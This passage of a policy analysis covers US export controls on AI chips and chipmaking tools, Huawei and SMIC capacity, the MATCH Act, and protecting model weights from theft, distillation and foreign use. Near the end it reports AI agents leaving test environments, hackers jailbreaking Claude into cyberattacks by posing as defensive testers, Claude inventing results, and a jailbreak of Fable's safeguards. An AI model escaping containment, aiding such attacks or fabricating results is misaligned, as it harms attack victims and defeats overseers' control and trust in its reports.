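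Huang had also said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China, once arguing that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and couldn't fit in a backpack. Reuters notes that smugglers send servers through companies in third countries instead. Nvidia's defenders reply that it can't track every product after selling it. That is a reasonable point, but it is also a reason to require tracking.

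On 30 November Nvidia said it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for US government audits. This undercuts the claim that tracking is technically infeasible. The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but not every foreign buyer of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would also run the system despite profiting from chip sales, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

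## How fast China can make its own chips

Location checks can't find chips that China makes itself, only those that American companies sold. How many chips China can make depends mainly on the chipmaking tools in its factories, which is why CNAS and many other supporters of controls care more about tools than about chips.

As a rough calculation, suppose a Chinese factory starts 10,000 wafers a month on a process good enough for AI chips. At the low yield in the example below, it would get about 28 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips from each wafer, or 3.4 million a year. An Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so a year's output would equal about 1.7 million H100s. All the H200s and AMD chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 equal between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100s. Those chips would be a one-time supply, but the factory could repeat its output every year for as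 long as its machines ran. China's current output is well below this, mostly because China lacks the memory to go with the processors.

### What each machine can print

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror gathers. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the design of the mask that carries the pattern. Engineers have lowered k1 over decades, but it can't go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, raise the numerical aperture with a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

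| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Realistic k1 | Smallest feature (nm) | Closest spacing of lines (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 56 | 112 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 | 77 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 | 26 |

The last column is twice the smallest feature, because every line needs a gap beside it.

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, puts some wires much closer together than 77 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone chip made on this process and measured it for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their report, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, puts the finest wires 32.5 nanometres apart, those in the next three layers 38, 40 and 44, and those further up 80 or more. An immersion machine can print only the wires 80 or more apart in one exposure. By the formula, an EUV machine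 could in principle print them all that way.

SMIC gets the finer wires by multiplying the lines after printing them:

1. The machine prints lines about 77 nanometres apart.
2. Other tools coat the lines with a thin film, then etch it so that it remains only on the two sides of each line.
3. Another etch removes the original lines and leaves the side walls standing. There are now twice as many lines, about 38 nanometres apart.
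4. For the finest layer, the machine instead prints lines about 130 nanometres apart. The factory treats the first set of walls as new lines and repeats steps 2 and 3, which leaves lines about 32.5 nanometres apart.

This method makes only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them where wires should end. For other patterns, the factory splits the design between two or more masks and exposes the wafer with each in turn. Every exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres.

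The extra steps take up machine time that could go to other wafers, and each step can ruin chips. If 40 additional steps each ruined one chip in a hundred, only 67 per cent would survive. Ahmad and Wagner found that TSMC's comparable N6 process needs the doubling but not the second round. SMIC still fits slightly more transistors into the same area, 113 million per square millimetre against 108 million, so it has matched an older TSMC process, though with more steps. TSMC's newer N3P fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

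### Good chips from one wafer

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to catch one than a small die. A simple model of yield, the share of dies that work, is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. If those yields apply to a die of 400 square millimetres, the formula gives about 0.23 defects per square centimetre at 40 per cent yield and 0.06 at 80 per cent. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about that size, while its predecessor, the 910C, used two of about 665 square millimetres.

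| Die size | Dies on a 300 mm wafer | Good dies, few defects | Good dies, many defects | Finished chips (two dies each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 143 | 114 (80%) | 57 (40%) | 57 or 28 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 55 (69%) | 17 (22%) | 27 or 8 |

The yields here are estimates, and the example ignores chips that fail during packaging and flawed dies that manufacturers rescue by switching off the damaged part, but it still shows why Huawei would shrink its dies. The smaller size gives about twice as much working silicon per wafer when defects are common, but only slightly more when they are rare. The low yield also doubles the cost of the silicon in each chip, before counting the extra steps.

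### The rules on tools from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and SMIC never received the one it had ordered the year before. The American controls of October 2022 covered many kinds of tool, but only for factories making advanced chips. Tom's Hardware gives the thresholds as processors below the 16/14-nanometre generation, DRAM below 18 nanometres, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Chinese factories making older chips could still buy most machines. The rules also placed restrictions on Americans servicing tools in advanced factories, so companies such as Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out.

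These rules left American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling. After months of talks, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of tool in July 2023. The Dutch did the same for the newest immersion DUV machines that September and added two older models a year later.

In December 2024 BIS extended its rules to more types of equipment. It added 140 companies to the Entity List, including many Chinese toolmakers, and introduced a direct product rule covering tools going to certain named factories. The same package restricted HBM, which China had been buying freely from South Korea. BIS did not list CXMT, the memory company Huawei now depends on for domestic HBM.

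Washington has also used these controls as leverage in negotiations. In 2025 it placed broad restrictions on chip design software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, then lifted them less than two months later in a trade deal over rare earths, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei still can't buy the software because the company is on the Entity List.

### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in export controls is in DUV machines. The Dutch require licences for certain immersion models but still approve many sales. The older models have the same numerical aperture as the newer ones, so they can print features just as small. The main difference is that they align successive exposures less accurately, which lowers the yield of advanced chips but does not prevent their production.

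Chinese companies bought chipmaking tools heavily while they could. According to Hindustan Times, their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The fall could mean that the rules are working, or that Chinese factories have stocked up.

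ASML still provides Chinese chipmakers with spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. They rely on these to keep production going and to get better results from machines they already own. Chinese toolmakers also buy foreign lasers, optics and power supplies for their own machines. Cutting off parts and servicing would therefore affect both the machines China has bought and those it is trying to build.

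Rules aimed at named companies also become less effective once those companies' knowledge spreads to others. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. A Chinese buyer can also order tools for a factory that makes older chips and later use those tools, or the people trained on them, to make advanced chips.

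### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is meant to close these gaps by pressing allies to adopt the same controls. A House draft of 27 March 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), named 15 Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers or their suppliers. The Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 13 April. A week later the House committee received a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

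| | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of the listed tools to China | Officials must refuse licences | Officials presume refusal |
| Servicing in restricted factories | Officials must refuse licences | Companies need a licence, with no set policy of refusal |
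| Tools covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV machines, plus several other kinds, including tools for the vertical connections in HBM | Tools in certain existing BIS categories, plus all tools that already face a presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions would require officials to negotiate with allies first. If an ally doesn't adopt equivalent controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's companies. The bills would cover practically every modern chipmaking tool, because they treat a foreign machine as subject to American law if it contains any American parts or even one chip made with American technology.

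Both would restrict sales of the listed tools to the whole of China, which addresses the problem of knowledge spreading between factories. They exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as TSMC's in Nanjing. Chinese toolmakers would face a broader ban that also covers parts. Under the House text, officials would be asked to consider controls on components such as lasers, optics and the chucks that hold a wafer in place.

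A tool would generally count as a chokepoint only if China doesn't make a comparable one in volume. Under the Senate bill's strict definition, chipmakers elsewhere would have to be as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's, and Chinese output would have to meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other restricted countries. The test is sensible because refusing to sell something China already makes well only costs the seller money. But it also means that controls on a tool could lapse once China has replaced it.

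The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to TrendForce. In July, lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the annual defence act along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, a step that Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By 11 November, the Senate's defence bill contained all three. Administration officials had by then given technical comments on the MATCH Act but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Dutch government is lobbying against the act.

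The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, and the final text of the defence act due to carry it wasn't public. Eastland reports one late change, which replaces an outright ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement to get American permission. That matches the House text. Hindustan Times says allies would get eight months to comply, which could be the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension. If the president signs the act in late December, restrictions on foreign companies would follow between late May and October 2027. Chinese factories would have until then to buy more machines, and the House and Senate versions both mention the risk of stockpiling.

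### What SMIC can do without EUV

The best evidence on SMIC comes from taking its chips apart, because the company publishes little about its advanced processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 packs transistors much less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects the process to have "significant yield challenges" because of the repeated patterning. No one outside SMIC has published a measured yield. The 40 per cent figure is an estimate, and it may not apply to AI chips, which are much larger than phone chips.

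SMIC's chips perform worse than TSMC's even at the same transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner found that Huawei's phone chip performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's power-saving cores does 20 per cent better on integer arithmetic with 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's design. Inefficient chips are less of a problem in data centres because China has plenty of cheap electricity, but they still use up scarce factory capacity.

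Analysts disagree about how much denser SMIC can make its chips. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible next process with about 20 per cent more transistors in the same area, roughly equal to TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020. It would require SMIC to use quadruple patterning on more layers. A later process could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, but would cost even more. Both views may be right, because a process that works in theory can still cost too much or yield too few working chips for mass production. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

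### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

Anthropic cites an estimate by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures come from CFR's aggressive scenario, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The median scenario assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei at under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei doubles production, because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the speed of its chips.

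Epoch AI reached a similar result by estimating how much memory Huawei can get. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's range. However, both estimates rely on the companies' published plans, and among Chinese chipmakers they cover only Huawei, leaving out Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon.

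Huawei's chips compare better on some measures. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters most for answering users' questions. Huawei also connects many more chips into a single system to make up for the weakness of each one. It plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027.

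Training is harder. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to CFR. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia (Epoch AI). But Zhipu has since trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

### How much of this was made in China

Much of Huawei's recent chip production relied on foreign parts. CFR estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei through intermediaries in 2023 and 2024, while CSIS estimates about two million. A 910C needs two dies, so these would be enough for between 1 and 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so the TSMC dies could have supplied the whole year's production. Investigators who took apart a sample 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from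 Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei's plans support this reading. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has a lower total processing performance than the 910C it replaces. CFR thinks this could mean that SMIC made few or none of the earlier chips. Epoch AI attributes the drop to yield, as in the example above. Huawei's growth through 2025 therefore shows how well it got around the controls, but is weak evidence of how well it can manufacture without foreign help.

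The memory was also foreign. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year get their memory from these sources:

| Memory | Chips (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
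| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM for the newest model | 80,000 |

The chips with slower memory work well when a model is reading a question, because arithmetic matters more than memory speed at that stage, but they are worse when it is writing the answer.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would be about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. That is even with CXMT increasing the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast that Epoch AI uses. By then, memory would no longer be the only obstacle. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from about three. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output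 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

These forecasts are sensitive to smuggling, CXMT's yield and changes in chip design. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Chinese toolmakers and the EUV prototype

China still buys many foreign chipmaking tools, even as its own suppliers replace some of them. Its imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to an NBC News report summarised in *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China*. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The estimate covers all kinds of tools, so the Chinese share could consist mostly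 of cleaning and etching machines, which are easier to build than lithography machines.

China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that filled most of a factory floor. The machine could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A working light source is a serious achievement, but a production machine also needs near-perfect mirrors and has to run reliably all day. ASML needed many years after its first prototypes to build one. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be available until after 2030.

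Barring ASML from servicing its machines in China might help China's own efforts. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would then probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. That is a reason to allow some servicing under license, as the latest version of the MATCH Act would, though ASML's local staff could also leave for a Chinese company under the present rules.

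### Does denial speed up substitution?

Jensen Huang and Daniel Castro argue that denying American products to China speeds up its replacement of foreign chips and tools with its own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the same about the MATCH Act, according to Zhang. Supporters of controls reply that China would do so anyway, and that denial makes the process slower and more expensive. Each side has a commercial or political reason to believe its own account, so the order of events is better evidence than either side's claims.

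China was already funding efforts to replace foreign chip technology with its own before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with about 204 billion in 2019. SMIC had also begun shipping its first 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022. A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in 2024. Its larger size may be a response to the controls, but the second fund was also larger than the first.

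Huawei is the best example of export controls helping China's chip industry. It was one of TSMC's largest customers, and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, until American rules cut it off in 2020. Without those rules, it would have had little reason to move to a worse manufacturer. By 2023 it was selling phones with chips made by SMIC, and Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have since built their own design software. The cutoff clearly gave SMIC a demanding customer that it wouldn't otherwise have had, but it also left Huawei with worse chips than TSMC would have made.

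Huang now puts Nvidia's share of AI chips in China at zero, which seems at first to support his argument. In May 2026 he had told investors to expect nothing from China and said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, as Eastland notes, so the zero refers only to the more advanced chips in dispute.

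But Beijing's own policies also contributed to this. After Washington allowed the H20 back into China in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Beijing later told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. In November, Reuters reported that the government had also banned foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* describes shipments of Nvidia's H200 as stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese alternatives.

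CFR considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because China is so short of computing power that any American chip would help. But when the United States offered the much better H200, Beijing still held back purchases. It may be holding out for Blackwell, or it may want to guarantee Huawei a market. If it wants to protect Huawei, American willingness to sell chips won't slow China's switch to its own, because the Chinese government will decide how many American chips its companies can buy.

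Chinese executives describe both the shortage of chips and the shift to domestic ones. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones and that it compensated by linking many together. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has complained about the chip bans, and Tencent and Alibaba have told investors about relying on domestic chips. These statements fit together if the bans increase demand for Chinese chips without doing much to increase the supply.

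That distinction explains much of the disagreement. Huawei currently can't get enough HBM to meet Chinese demand, so an extra customer adds little to its output, and another buyer would probably replace any customer it lost to Nvidia. American sales would therefore add to China's computing power without hurting Huawei much. CFR estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

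The argument for selling American chips to China gets stronger if Chinese factories have spare capacity. Bernstein projects that they will by 2028, according to Forkast, with domestic production rising from 17 per cent of the market in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. Huawei would then have to compete for orders, and American chips could take revenue from it. Epoch AI's forecasts make spare capacity look unlikely, though the projections may differ because Bernstein measures what the market will buy and Epoch AI compares total computing power with Nvidia's.

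Restricting sales of chipmaking tools to China already involves a trade-off. Those sales help pay for research at ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and Chinese factories that can't buy their machines have to try local ones. Chinese toolmakers learn from every factory that uses their machines, so the restrictions probably speed up Chinese toolmaking to some extent. Extra demand doesn't help a chip designer in the same way if it lacks the memory to make more chips. The case for restricting tools depends on delaying Chinese chipmaking for long enough to matter, which is more plausible for lithography than for tools that Chinese companies can nearly match.

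### What would settle the question

The most direct test of China's progress will be Huawei's output in 2027, once its foreign dies and memory have run out. If Epoch AI and CFR are right, Huawei will still produce only roughly 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. A much higher figure, from chips with SMIC dies and CXMT memory, would mean that China is replacing foreign parts faster than supporters of the controls expect. Investigators would need to take the chips apart to confirm this, because the 2025 production figures looked like Chinese progress until investigators found parts from TSMC and Samsung.

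Researchers could also compare different kinds of tool. If denial speeds up substitution, Chinese toolmakers should gain ground fastest where foreign companies can't sell. The comparison should be between tools that are about equally hard to build, because China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and still has no production machine of its own, but EUV is also the hardest tool to build. Bernstein's overall share doesn't separate the different kinds of tool.

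The effect of chip sales would be clearest if Beijing let its companies buy H200s freely for a year or so. If Huang is right, Huawei would lose orders and cut back its plans. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the H200 sales would only have added to China's computing power. Beijing's limits on purchases have so far prevented this test.

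## Protecting models from theft, copying and foreign use

China may need until the 2030s to build its own EUV machines, but it could copy a finished American model in hours. Training a frontier model takes thousands of H100s for months, while about a dozen can hold the finished model. A country that obtains the weights skips the training run and the experiments before it, so a chip shortage no longer limits how good its AI is, only how many copies it can run.

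Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to take it. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. A foreign government can also open an account and use the model like any other customer.

### Theft of the weights

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for AI companies, each meant to protect against a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

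| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what that attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
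| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights in its summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Even the highest security level, SL5, does not guarantee protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the best state hackers.

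*Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, says that no company publishes its security level and that some laboratories still keep weights on researchers' own machines. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. The companies' own policies fit that estimate. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covers criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks and SL4 only for models that could automate AI research. If these judgements still hold, the laboratories can probably keep out criminals but not a determined Chinese intelligence agency, the attacker that matters most for the democracies' lead.

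The same post estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there sooner. SL5 would slow a laboratory down because researchers would work on isolated networks without their usual cloud tools, the company would vet staff much more thoroughly, and new software would need checking before it was installed on systems that handle the weights. Nobody has published a measurement of how large the slowdown would be. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, so the post predicts that governments will have to share the cost.

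Model weights are harder to protect in a data centre that serves customers, because a thief can hide them in the outgoing traffic. Suppose the data centre answers a million users at once and sends each of them 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at about 4 bytes a token. Its legitimate traffic would be 200 megabytes a second, and a thief who hid the weights in one per cent of that could take out a terabyte in about six days. A research cluster with no customers could limit outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, and the same theft would take more than three years. Limits on outgoing data therefore work best for unreleased models, which are also the ones a rival would most want.

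No public case has shown that anyone stole the weights of a leading American model. The clearest proven theft involved know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them while he was involved with Chinese start-ups. RAND has since extended its framework to this kind of knowledge. It is harder to contain than weights, which a company can lock in one building, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of engineers who may change jobs.

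Several laboratories also disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had left test environments, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. The barriers inside these companies can therefore fail without an outside attacker.

### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to make a small model almost as good as a large one, and laboratories routinely use it on their own models. In the original method, the small model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) gives to each possible next word. Training reduces this quantity:

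loss = sum over all words w of p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ q(w))

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word and q(w) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree on every word. Someone who pays for access to another company's model usually sees only the words it chose, without the full probabilities, so each example teaches the student less. The procedure is then:

1. Write many prompts for the abilities the student lacks, such as fixing software.
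2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, with as much of the reasoning as the teacher shows.
3. Train the student to produce the same answers.
4. If possible, also ask the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, and train the student to score well.

Through distillation, a student model can pick up its teacher's ways of reasoning, using tools and recognizing correct answers. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or design, and a small student can't hold all of a large teacher's knowledge. It also learns mostly what the prompts cover, so it can do well on familiar tests and worse on unusual tasks. Distillation therefore mainly helps a laboratory that already has a strong model.

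Three American companies described such campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, but didn't name a company. OpenAI told the House committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek had used third parties to disguise their access to OpenAI's models, but didn't publish a total.

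If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 per cent of the nearly 15 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. It is far too little to build a model from, but plenty for fine-tuning one. At $15 per million tokens, it would cost less than half a million dollars.

In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the government would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the organisations to account. He conceded that models made this way don't match the originals overall, though they can look comparable on selected tests. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, under which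 the government would identify foreign organisations that carry out such distillation and could sanction them. Eastland doesn't list it among the AI bills in the annual defence act.

Almost all the evidence of copying comes from companies that compete with the accused, and ordinary use can look much like copying. A laboratory that tested Claude on 30 sets of 1,000 questions, five times each, would send 150,000 prompts, about as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Testing is a much less likely explanation for the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to that model within a day, which suggests that whoever sent it wanted to train on the outputs of the best model available.

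The reported delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 gives the companies' claims some independent support. But any law against the practice has to distinguish it from legitimate work. Many start-ups and universities train small models on the answers of large ones, and the internet is full of AI-written text. A Chinese laboratory could also buy the answers from a reseller, and the American company would see only the reseller's account.

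### The weight controls of January 2025

Restrictions on copying models depend mainly on company rules, but the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models under export control. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule covered models with private weights if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Companies in the eighteen favoured allied countries could receive the weights if they stored them securely. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. A new direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced with controlled American chips.

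Openly published weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open model would therefore shorten the list of controlled models, whichever country released it.

The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights never had much effect, because the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. They also covered only the transfer of weights, not foreigners sending questions to a model on an American server.

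Foreign access to a model can be dangerous too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive security tests and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which they breached. Claude also exaggerated and invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

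### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected defenders. Fable 5, for general use, was the same model with much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

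The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could enable "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

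Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported this, reporting that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get elsewhere, including from China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it.

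The legal basis was also new, though the department used the same kind of letter that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power over emerging technologies and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, though BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally isn't one. WilmerHale raises the same objection to the November rule on rented chips.

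Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would have been on firmer legal ground, but it would not have restricted customers' use of the model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, some of whom were needed to fix the safeguards. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a small model that screens requests). Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable,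 Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

The government was also limiting access without formal orders. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that, at the White House's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that officials had approved. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term practice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that he favoured safety testing but not "the government picking the customers".

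### How allies took it

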